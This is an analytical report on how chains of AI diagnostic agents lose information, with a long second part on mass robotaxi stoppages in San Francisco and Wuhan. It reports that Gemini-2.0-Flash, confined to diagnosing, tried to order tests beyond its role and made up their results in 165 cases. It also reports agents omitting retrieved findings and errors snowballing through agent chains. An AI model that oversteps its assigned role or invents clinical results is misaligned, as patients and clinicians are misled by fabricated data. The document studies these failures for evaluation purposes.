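The gathering score rewarded the wrong behaviour. Clinical guidelines recommend certain kinds of examination, laboratory test and scan for each condition. Coverage is the share of those kinds for which the agent requested at least one item. The score divides coverage by the average number of tests per patient, so an agent can raise its score by ordering fewer tests. Because of this risk, Bedi and colleagues required coverage above 50%. GPT-4o's coverage was 64% when it worked alone but fell to 46% in the chain, which would have disqualified it. Across all the systems, the score had almost no correlation with correct diagnoses.

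The laboratory score has a similar gap. It counts only values from tests that an agent ordered, so a chain can score well by labelling a few values correctly even if it never ordered other tests it needed. The chain built from the best parts ordered fewer than two laboratory tests per patient, and the most accurate chain ordered more than four.

Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 78.0% when it ordered the tests itself, but in the chain it had to diagnose from whatever GPT-4o had collected. In 165 of the 1,190 cases, it tried to order more tests, which its role did not allow, and then made up the results. Among the 174 cases that only the most accurate chain got right, made-up results accounted for 81 failures and insufficient information for 63.

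Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models were incompatible because each family formats and communicates information in its own way, so facts get lost or misread between them. Their full results suggest a more specific explanation: GPT-4o ordered too little when gathering information, and Gemini-2.0-Flash filled the gaps with inventions when naming the diagnosis. When separate GPT-4o agents did all three jobs, the chain was right in 71.0% of cases. Replacing only the gatherer with Gemini-2.0-Flash raised this to 77.3%. With GPT-4o gathering and GPT-4.1 interpreting, accuracy was 71.9% when Llama-3.3-70b named the diagnosis, 70.6% with Claude-3.5-Sonnet and 67.7% with Gemini-2.0-Flash, although Gemini-2.0-Flash had been the best diagnostician of those three when working alone.

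The second loss is a real interaction between agents, since the ranking of the diagnosticians changed with the information they received. But the hand-off itself is probably not the cause, because every agent in these chains received the complete conversation so far. The third agent could therefore see each result that the first had obtained, and the facts it lacked were mostly ones that no agent had requested. Bedi and colleagues also found that chains of three different models did somewhat worse than chains with a repeated model, though the difference was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Four of the six mixed chains used GPT-4o as the gatherer, which alone could explain the difference.

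Dividing diagnosis among a chain of agents did not improve accuracy on average, but the effect varied by model. Working alone, OpenAI's o3-mini ordered almost no tests and diagnosed 63.5% of cases correctly, relying mostly on the patient's history. A chain of three copies, the first of which only gathered information, ordered 5.4 tests per patient and was right in 77.0% of cases. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 74.0% alone to 54.0% in a chain.

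These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and the data come from one hospital and four conditions. But later work points to the same weak step. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood cancer cases, with each model having to request information over three rounds. The best model reached 68.1%. The share of the available data that a model requested predicted its accuracy better than any other single factor, and several models settled on a diagnosis after requesting one or two items.

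### An illustration: the finding that the summary leaves out

Many chains of agents pass on a summary instead of the whole conversation, so a fact that one agent finds can fail to reach the next. In an invented case, a 71-year-old man has sudden pain in his left side and a trace of blood in his urine. The first agent finds a two-year-old scan report in his record, which shows that his aorta, the main artery of the abdomen, was 5.2 centimetres wide, more than twice the normal width. The agent's summary describes the pain, the urine test and an earlier kidney stone, but omits the scan because a doctor had ordered it for an unrelated complaint.

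The second agent reads the summary, diagnoses another kidney stone and recommends painkillers. A kidney stone is the best explanation for the information it has. If it had seen the scan, it would first have had to rule out a leaking aorta, which can kill within hours.

| What the hospital checks | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the first agent find the relevant reports? | Pass |
| Is every statement in the summary true? | Pass |
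| Does the diagnosis follow from the summary? | Pass |
| Does the diagnosis fit the patient? | Fail |

Testing each agent separately can miss information lost between them. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first agent finds the decisive fact in 95% of cases, and the second agent is right 90% of the time when it has that fact and 10% of the time when it doesn't. From these two scores a hospital would expect 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86% correct diagnoses. But if the first agent's summary leaves out the fact in a fifth of the cases where it was found, the second agent receives it only 76% of the time. The chain is then right in 0.76 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1, or 71% of cases. Neither agent's score reflects this 15-point drop. A tester can measure the loss by running the second agent twice on each case, once with the summary and once with the full record. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison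 between groups whose members each held only some of the facts and agents that had all of them.

A similar loss can happen inside a single agent. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in which agents work with electronic health records, describes a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a patient whose adrenal glands produced too little hormone. The agent retrieved the recorded diagnosis code but left it out of its output. It then misidentified the form of the disease and recommended an unnecessary drug that can cause high blood pressure.

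The hospital could add a check for omissions, but automatic checkers are poor at this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that language models grading AI-written clinical notes check what a note contains but overlook missing information. Splitting the check into separate steps and considering each fact individually raised the score on paired notes from 0.67 to about 0.8. Even so, with false alarms held below 10%, these checkers flagged fewer than a quarter of the notes with omissions.

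A check at the end of a chain of agents may come too late to catch errors. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false claims through a chain of agents writing financial analyses, where each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Without verification, 60.7% of the false claims remained at the end. A final check reduced this only to 58.4%, because earlier agents had rewritten the figures into prose that nobody could compare with the original. A final reviewer in the case of the man with the kidney stone would have the same problem unless it could open the record.

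It is harder to say how often clinical chains drop facts in this way. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), for example, assumes its agents communicate without error, and lists lost, shortened or gradually distorted messages as a topic for future research.

### Testing the whole chain

Bedi and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the complete system against clinical outcomes, and that regulators require evidence at that level. Later evaluations have adopted parts of this advice. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), in which an agent audits patient records, cites their result as a reason to follow an investigation from first search to verdict and to report each measure separately. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) also found, outside medicine, that combining the models that performed best individually often did not produce the best system.

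Such tests require many runs. Eight models can fill three roles in 512 ways, and Bedi and colleagues tested 26 of them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents and their connections may change after deployment, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers need to repeat each test many times. Replacing one model with a newer one also creates a new combination, for which the old result may not hold.

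Component scores are still useful for locating a fault once the whole chain has failed, and sometimes they predict the overall result. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic chain with separate stages for routing, specialist reasoning and safety checks. A test of the first stage alone agreed with the test of all stages, but *MDIA* advises other teams not to count on this. It also shows that the test itself can distort a score. Changing how the software condensed a multi-turn conversation moved the headline result by about six points, although the agents' answers were identical.

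### A panel of doctors played by one model

Microsoft's MAI-DxO (the letters stand for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) shows that coordination can improve the search for information. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe a single language model that plays five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
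- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the requested tests exist and that the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. One model plays every role, so findings do not have to pass between models that behave differently. The important information gap is between the panel and the Gatekeeper, another language model that has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the panel specifically requests it.

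Nori and colleagues used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They priced each investigation at $300 per visit plus the price of each test at a large American health system. The main comparison used OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
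| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |

In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the answer with a targeted test, at a cost of $795.

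With o3, a single panel produced a statistically significant fall in cost, but its three-point gain in accuracy was not significant. Accuracy rose more with weaker models, and the average gain across models was 11 points. The comparison with physicians therefore mostly reflects how strong o3 already was, and is weak evidence of the panel's value.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) criticise that comparison in *AI vs doctors*, objecting that the physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, that 21 generalists are too few to represent the profession, and that the journal had selected the cases for being atypical. Nori and colleagues banned internet searches because the cases are online, and they acknowledge that a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. They also note that none of the patients was healthy, so the test could not show how often MAI-DxO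 would diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person. This is a major gap for hospitals, because a system that orders tests readily may do well on rare diseases but burden other patients.

A version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 answers one objection by including physicians who could use references. Park Jeong-min (2026), in iNews24's *의사보다 낫네*, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the complex cases, compared with 22% for physicians without references and 36% for those who could use textbooks and internet searches. On emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. References closed part of the gap, but the physicians were still generalists and internists. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the results depend heavily on the underlying model, and the orchestrator's gains are limited in emergencies. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83%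 on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation cannot establish what happens to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study comparing the system's recommendations with doctors' at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records Bedi and colleagues used.

### Orchestrators under heavy load

Orchestrators have a clearer advantage when many separate tasks arrive at once. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave batches of 5 to 80 tasks either to one agent or to an orchestrator that sent each task to its own worker. Each task was to find a research abstract, extract a detail from a discharge note or calculate a dose. Across four models, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks to 16.6% with 80. With an orchestrator, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 65.3%.

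With 80 tasks, the best model, GPT-4.1-mini, still completed 91.4% correctly when it used an orchestrator, compared with 33.9% as a single agent. The orchestrated system also used about one sixty-fifth as many tokens, because no worker had to reread the other tasks. It took about three times as long as the single agent with five tasks, but a little over a third as long with 80.

Klang and colleagues attribute the gain to isolation, since each worker sees only the material for its own task. This is an advantage when tasks are unrelated, as they were here, but in a diagnosis it would keep the old scan from the agent that needs it. The experiment also used prepared data and involved no diagnostic reasoning, and some of the single agent's large batches produced no usable answer. The experiment supports using orchestrators to sort a hospital's routine requests, but does not show that they can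 safely divide one patient's case.

Results in diagnosis are more mixed. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* tested models on written cases in which a headache might signal a dangerous disease. Dividing the work among agents did not reliably help by itself, but it did when the agents' instructions also followed clinical guidelines. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark in which general clinical agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens for accuracy gains of 0.5% to 8.9%, none of them statistically significant.

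### What hospitals learned from human hand-offs

Hospitals were losing information at shift changes long before they used AI agents. The best-known remedy is I-PASS, a fixed structure for handing over patients. MDedge lists its parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the case so the outgoing doctor can check whether it was understood.

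Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, studied the I-PASS handoff program in nine hospitals, across 10,740 admissions of children. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Injuries caused by these errors fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions.

The study compared errors at each hospital before and after the program. Researchers measured errors for six months, trained the junior doctors over the next six, and measured again for six more (Medical Xpress, 2014). The two measurement periods began a year apart, so seasonal differences are unlikely to explain the change in errors. But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the program, so other improvements in care that year could have contributed. The hospitals also introduced communication training, observation of hand-offs and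 a campaign to keep the program going, and the study cannot separate the effect of the five-part structure from the effects of these other measures.

Later studies partly support the result. Boston Children's Hospital's *I-PASS this patient to you* reports that harmful events fell by almost half in a study of 32 hospitals, including adult and community hospitals. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written hand-offs and found that eight of nine elements improved over 18 months, but found no significant change in outcomes such as readmission. More complete hand-offs do not necessarily bring patients a measurable benefit, so a chain of AI agents needs its final diagnoses tested as well as its summaries.

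Having the receiver restate the summary would not have been enough for the man with the enlarged aorta, because the second agent could have repeated it perfectly without learning of the scan. A required entry for contingency plans might have helped more, because the first agent would have had to consider what else could cause the pain, and the old scan would then have been relevant.

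## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

Remote assistance, in which staff at a distance respond to cars' requests for help, works as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many cars belonging to Waymo, the leading American robotaxi operator, needed help at the same time. Three months later, at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in traffic in Wuhan. There is very little public record of the Wuhan stoppage, but the San Francisco one is well documented because a regulator questioned Waymo and the city filed its own records.

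### The afternoon of the blackout

On 30 January, Waymo (2026) answered questions about the blackout in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger service by driverless cars. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the fire, police and emergency management departments. In the table, the times for the dark signals, the recall of cars, the surge in requests and the suspension come from Waymo, and the rest comes from the city.

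| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| noon | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. |
| about 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline. |
| about 5 pm | Cars' requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number. |
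| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call the hotline to have that car moved. |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a burning building, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call the hotline because a Waymo car is blocking a second fire unit. |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold. |
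| about 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff call again about the ambulance. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day. |

A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and it can usually cross without help. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote assistance before crossing, and it stays where it is until someone replies. From about 5 pm, replies took longer than usual, and some cars waited at junctions that were already congested.

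Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show trouble well before 5 pm, with firefighters blocked at 2:20 and hotline calls from about 3. The records don't show why those cars had stopped, so both accounts may be right.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets, because cars still had to park or drive back to a depot, and a car waiting at a junction for an answer kept waiting. This probably explains why reports peaked after 6 pm, although people may also have reported some cars long after the cars stopped.

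### What the figures count

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. The commission counts a stop only if the car "cannot proceed" without outside help, such as an answer from remote assistance. In over 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to fetch it.

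Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, as does a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. That is nearly twice as many cars as Waymo had in the area, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

Waymo cautioned that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops. The total may also include cars that stopped in heavy traffic, waited behind another vehicle or reacted to erratic drivers. The company added that confirming whether a car needed the help it requested would take an expert review of each stop. The total is therefore an upper limit on the stops caused by late confirmations, and the true number is not public.

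The 96% figure also reflects only how the stops ended, so a car that blocked a junction for 40 minutes before driving away counts the same as one that waited for two. The city could not check durations or locations because Waymo treats its detailed reports to the commission as confidential.

San Francisco's own count is much smaller. SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of them involved more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven, a stopped Waymo car blocked public transport, once for 41 minutes. The agency warned that these records undercount the problem because staff put emergency work before paperwork and the city keeps the records for other purposes. It also counted multiple calls about the same incident as one. The two figures don't contradict each other,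 because SFMTA counted reported incidents while the 1,593 figure counts stops.

The two sides also differ on how often emergency crews had to move a car themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city documented at least four. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 other times.

### The second queue, on the telephone

While the cars waited for remote assistance, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a dispatcher on a day when emergency calls were more than 40% above average.

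The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Its crew knew which car was in the way, but the people who could arrange to move it were hard to reach. City records do not include the patient's outcome. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative told the commission in January that cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The fire department's records contain three, which is small beside 1,593 stops, but each involved crews on an emergency call.

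Waymo's hotline had also failed in an emergency before the blackout, which suggested that the company's human contacts could be overwhelmed. According to SFMTA, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

The city can also warn companies without telephoning them, by sending "avoid the area" messages. It sent two within five minutes of the fire call at 5:32, but a Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units. The car may have stopped there before the messages were sent. City departments later asked Waymo to feed these messages directly into its software, but at a hearing on 2 March the company's representative would not commit to doing so.

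### One cause and many separate requests

A single dark traffic signal is an ordinary event, and it is reasonable for a car to ask a person to confirm what it sees. Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars. Its staff could handle the requests because signals in different parts of a city seldom fail at the same time.

Staff who can handle independent requests for help can be overwhelmed when one event affects every car. Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 800 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, independently of the others. Staff will receive eight requests a minute on average and more than 16 in less than 1% of minutes, so a team that can answer 16 a minute will almost always keep up. If a blackout raises the chance to 10% for every car at once, requests will jump to an average of 80 a minute, five times what the team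 can handle, and stay there until the power returns or the cars leave.

In San Francisco, the requests about dark signals all had the same cause, but each car sent its own and needed a separate answer. When an assistant confirmed that one car could cross, the next car at the same junction did not receive that information. Meanwhile, the company had several signs of a widespread blackout. Signals had been dark since noon, and its own buildings had lost power by about 3 pm. But the cars received no message linking the dark signals in front of them to the wider blackout.

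One waiting robotaxi can also make others wait. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and a car stuck behind one that is waiting for an answer may need help itself. Answering requests strictly in order of arrival could then waste effort on cars that cannot move until another car does.

### An illustration: how the queue grows and how one message shrinks it

Waymo has not published how many requests its staff received or how quickly they answered, so the rates in this example are invented. If 30 requests arrive each minute and staff clear 20, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After *t* minutes, 10*t* requests are waiting, and a new one takes 10*t*/20 = *t*/2 minutes to reach the front.

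| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 55 | 550 | 27.5 minutes |

After four minutes, every new request leads to a stop long enough for the commission to count. The last row covers a period about as long as the one between the 5 pm surge and the suspension of service. A real queue would grow less steadily, because a car that is already waiting does not send a second request, while the cars stuck behind it may start sending their own.

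Suppose that 24 of the 30 requests each minute concern dark signals and six concern other things. After half an hour, the operator sends all its cars one message marking the blackout area and telling them to expect dark signals there and treat them as four-way stops without asking, unless something else looks wrong. If this removes five sixths of the requests about signals, ten requests still arrive each minute, four about signals and six about other things. The backlog then shrinks by ten a minute and disappears in another half an hour.

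Recovery is faster if waiting cars can also use the message. If the queue has the same mix of requests, 240 of the 300 concern dark signals, and the message settles 200 of those. Staff clear the remaining 100 in ten minutes. Without the message, the operator would need twice the staff to reduce the backlog at the same rate, clearing 40 requests a minute while 30 arrived.

The timing of a message matters as much as its content. If the operator had sent the message after four minutes, only 40 requests would have been waiting, and no car would have been stopped for more than two minutes.

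But the message also removes a check. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some of the blacked-out junctions in San Francisco, and a car that treated one of those junctions as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signal. Some of the cars' requests to staff that evening may have been worth sending. To judge how many to suppress, an operator needs to know how often its staff responded to a request about a dark signal by telling the car not to go.

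### How many people stand behind the cars

Two months after the blackout, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars. The agents do not watch the cars continuously, and a car's driving system may reject their advice.

Even if all 70 had dropped their other work, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars in the blackout area to look after. This is a rough comparison because the cars were not all there at the same time and the staffing figure dates from February. But it shows how a ratio that is comfortable on an ordinary day can become tight when one event affects more than a quarter of the fleet.

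About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on people so far away in an emergency. Waymo's director of product management replied that their location had played no part in the blackout. The published delays support him. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach an American centre and 250 to reach one abroad, a difference of a tenth of a second each way, while the cars were waiting for minutes. Location could matter more in a fast-moving situation, or if an assistant did not know the local rules of the road.

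It is harder to say whether 70 people are enough, since that depends on how often they have to step in. All seven American companies surveyed for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their remote staff do so. Waymo representatives told the San Francisco hearing that they can increase assistance when demand grows, but they could not say how many people they had added for surges. According to SFCTA, they also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation, though the company had published its worldwide totals two weeks earlier.

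The number of assistants may not have been the main limit. Spread over the 12 hours from noon to midnight, 7,000 crossings come to about ten a minute. If each had required half a minute of an assistant's time, five people could have handled the average load. The half minute is a guess, and answers probably took longer once the junctions were jammed. Still, five is far enough below 70 to suggest that the problem was requests arriving in bunches, or the way the company assigned them to its staff.

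### Criticism of the design

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, also suspected in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that requests had exceeded Waymo's capacity to handle them. He has seen operators with poor systems for sorting, queuing and reassigning excess requests, which can make delays grow faster than the shortage of staff would explain. He was speculating about Waymo, and also suggested that the blackout might have cut the cars' wireless connection or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo's account of a backlog, which he later added to his article, best fits his first explanation, though it leaves open whether the queue itself was badly run.

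Smith also objected that an operator may treat each car as independent when the cars are parts of one system. If robotaxi A blocks robotaxi B, staff have to free A first, even if B's request for help came in earlier. An assistant who sees one request at a time may not know that the two are connected. Adding more assistants would not fix this, because the missing information is already inside the operator's control centre.

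Another objection concerns the minimal risk condition, the industry standard's term for this stopped state. Smith has argued for four years that the definition should set minimum requirements, so that stopping just anywhere does not qualify. Under the standard, a level 4 system must handle its own failures, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

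Waymo could argue that most of its cars had not failed, because they waited briefly for a confirmation and then drove on, but that defence weakens as the wait grows. Several companies told Markey's office that if their cars cannot communicate with a remote assistant in time, they often reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. Waymo's filing describes cars that stayed at the junction until someone answered. A car that stops waiting after a fixed time and clears the junction would at least limit the harm from a long queue, provided it could find somewhere safe to go without help.

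Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and blamed an "operational management failure" by the company (Fortune, 2025). The evidence mostly supports him, since the cars crossed junctions where the traffic lights were out thousands of times. But the cars were also designed to wait indefinitely for an answer, so they blocked streets when answers came slowly.

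### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since introduced an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These measures correspond to the early warning and the single message to many cars in the worked example. SFCTA adds that Waymo has given its hotline staff more training and created a form of triage that sorts operational problems by urgency. This answers part of Smith's criticism, but Waymo has not described how the triage treats cars that block one another.

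SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also asked for data on the number, duration and location of stops. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability problem for the commission's rulemaking to address. At the March hearing, its representatives apologized and accepted responsibility for the communication failures. A state law that took effect in July requires operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. The 53-minute call was about 100 times as long as that limit.

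Waymo's two main technical fixes apply only to dark traffic signals, and the next disruptions had other causes. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that cars ran out of charge during the holiday and blocked traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets on 18 November 2026, and several robotaxis that could not get through caused traffic jams.

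Waymo was better prepared for the flood than it had been for the blackout. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company had followed the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, and it paused service at about 11 am. With fewer cars on the road, fewer can get stuck together, whatever the cause. But a substation fire can't be forecast like a storm. There is also no count of the November stops to compare with December's.

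### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

In Wuhan the cars themselves appear to have failed. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move. Some had stopped on elevated highways and ring roads, where drivers behind them ran into them. Police reported no injuries.

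Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 stopped cars to a traffic officer who spoke in a video. Other reports put the number between 80 and 100. Baidu has not confirmed any of these figures.

Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into fast traffic and called the police instead. Local media reported waits of nearly two hours. One passenger's screen displayed an instruction to stay in his seat because staff would arrive in about five minutes. When no one had come after ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault and told him he could leave. According to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and customer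 service answered only after more than 20 attempts.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that some passengers also noticed the app still showed their trip as normal. If so, the one channel meant to keep passengers informed did not show that their car had stopped. A broken connection between the cars and Baidu's servers could explain this, but an app that was slow to update could explain it equally well.

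### What investigators have and have not established

The police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", but called this judgement preliminary and said the investigation was continuing. The phrase is broad enough to cover a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's computers or in the network between them.

More specific explanations have weaker support. Apollo Go's customer service told passengers and local media that the network had behaved abnormally, but EVMagz noted that Baidu had issued no statement on the cause. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a fault in communication with Baidu's cloud computers or a weakness in the software could have triggered a "safe stop" in each car, and that the designers of this mechanism may not have considered what happens when many cars use it at once.

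Later articles tend to present the cloud theory as fact. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column by 数智研究社 published a hundred days after the event, states that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were, but it gives no source. Repeating the explanation adds no evidence for it, yet ten articles that repeat one unconfirmed statement can look like ten confirmations. The same problem produces false consensus among AI agents.

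On 2 April, a Wuhan transport bureau official promised that the city would publish the findings of its investigation and the corrections it had required. On 5 September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not disclosed the cause of the failure or how it had changed its system. The article relies on the preliminary police statement for the cause and cites no final findings.

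The cars had returned by then, and from early August passengers could book them again in three districts on the edge of the city. The restart was cautious and uneven. Riders in one district completed trips, while riders in another waited a long time without a car accepting their orders. Wuhan evidently allowed the service to resume, so officials may know more than they have released. No one has published an explanation that other operators, who might have the same weakness, could learn from.

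### China's pause on new permits

The outage had consequences beyond Baidu. In April, China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles, according to unnamed people cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and called for local reviews.

During the pause, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new pilot projects or expand into more cities, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*. Existing services elsewhere kept running. Bloomberg first reported the suspension, and the article notes that Reuters could not immediately verify it. Investors still reacted, and Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) records a 3.9% fall in Baidu's shares and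 smaller falls at its rivals.

The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that an industry-wide review ended in late June and that some cities then gradually began issuing permits again. One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. The pause therefore lasted roughly three months. The review's conclusions are not public, so it is unclear whether regulators found a weakness that several companies shared or only wanted to confirm that there was none.

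A draft national standard completed in June gives a better idea of what worries the authorities. According to 数智研究社's summary, an automated driving system must choose a reasonable course of action by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and may not leave the problem to remote operators. The timing does not prove that Wuhan's cars lost their connection, because such a standard takes a long time to write and the danger is obvious without the incident.

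### How far the two cases are alike

News reports often pair the two events. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily described both as safety mechanisms working as intended. That description doesn't match Waymo's account of San Francisco, in which the cars were waiting for a response and had not abandoned their trips. The table shows what the evidence supports.

| | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
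| Shared cause | A power failure darkened traffic signals | A "system failure", not further explained |
| Scale | 829 cars in the area, 1,593 stops | At least 100 cars, by one officer's estimate |
| Contact with remote staff | Requests got through, but answers came late | Unknown; unconfirmed reports of a lost connection |
| How the stops ended | Over 96% of the time the car drove on by itself | Police and company staff went to the cars; no figures |
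| Best evidence for the cause | The operator's filing to a regulator | A preliminary police statement |

In both cities, one cause affected many cars within a short time. Stopping is tolerable for one car, but it blocked traffic when many cars did it together. People in or near the stopped cars also had trouble reaching the operator in both cities. Further comparison would require knowing what failed in Wuhan.

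If the reports of a lost connection in Wuhan are correct, the two fleets would need different remedies. Waymo's cars could have received a message about the blackout, which would have removed most of the reason for their questions. A car that has lost contact with its operator cannot receive such a message, so it needs instructions stored on board, including where to stop and how to get out of a live lane on its own. If the fault was instead in the driving software, stored instructions might not have helped either, because the same faulty program would have had to carry them out.

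## A wrong answer about a school bus and two drones that hit the same crane

In San Francisco, remote assistance answered Waymo's cars late. About three weeks later, on 12 January 2026, it gave a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car drove past a school bus that was picking up children. In Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025, the problem was a missing warning. An Amazon delivery drone hit a crane, and more than seven minutes later a second drone took off and hit the same crane. No one was seriously hurt in Austin or Tolleson.

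### The bus on East Oltorf Street

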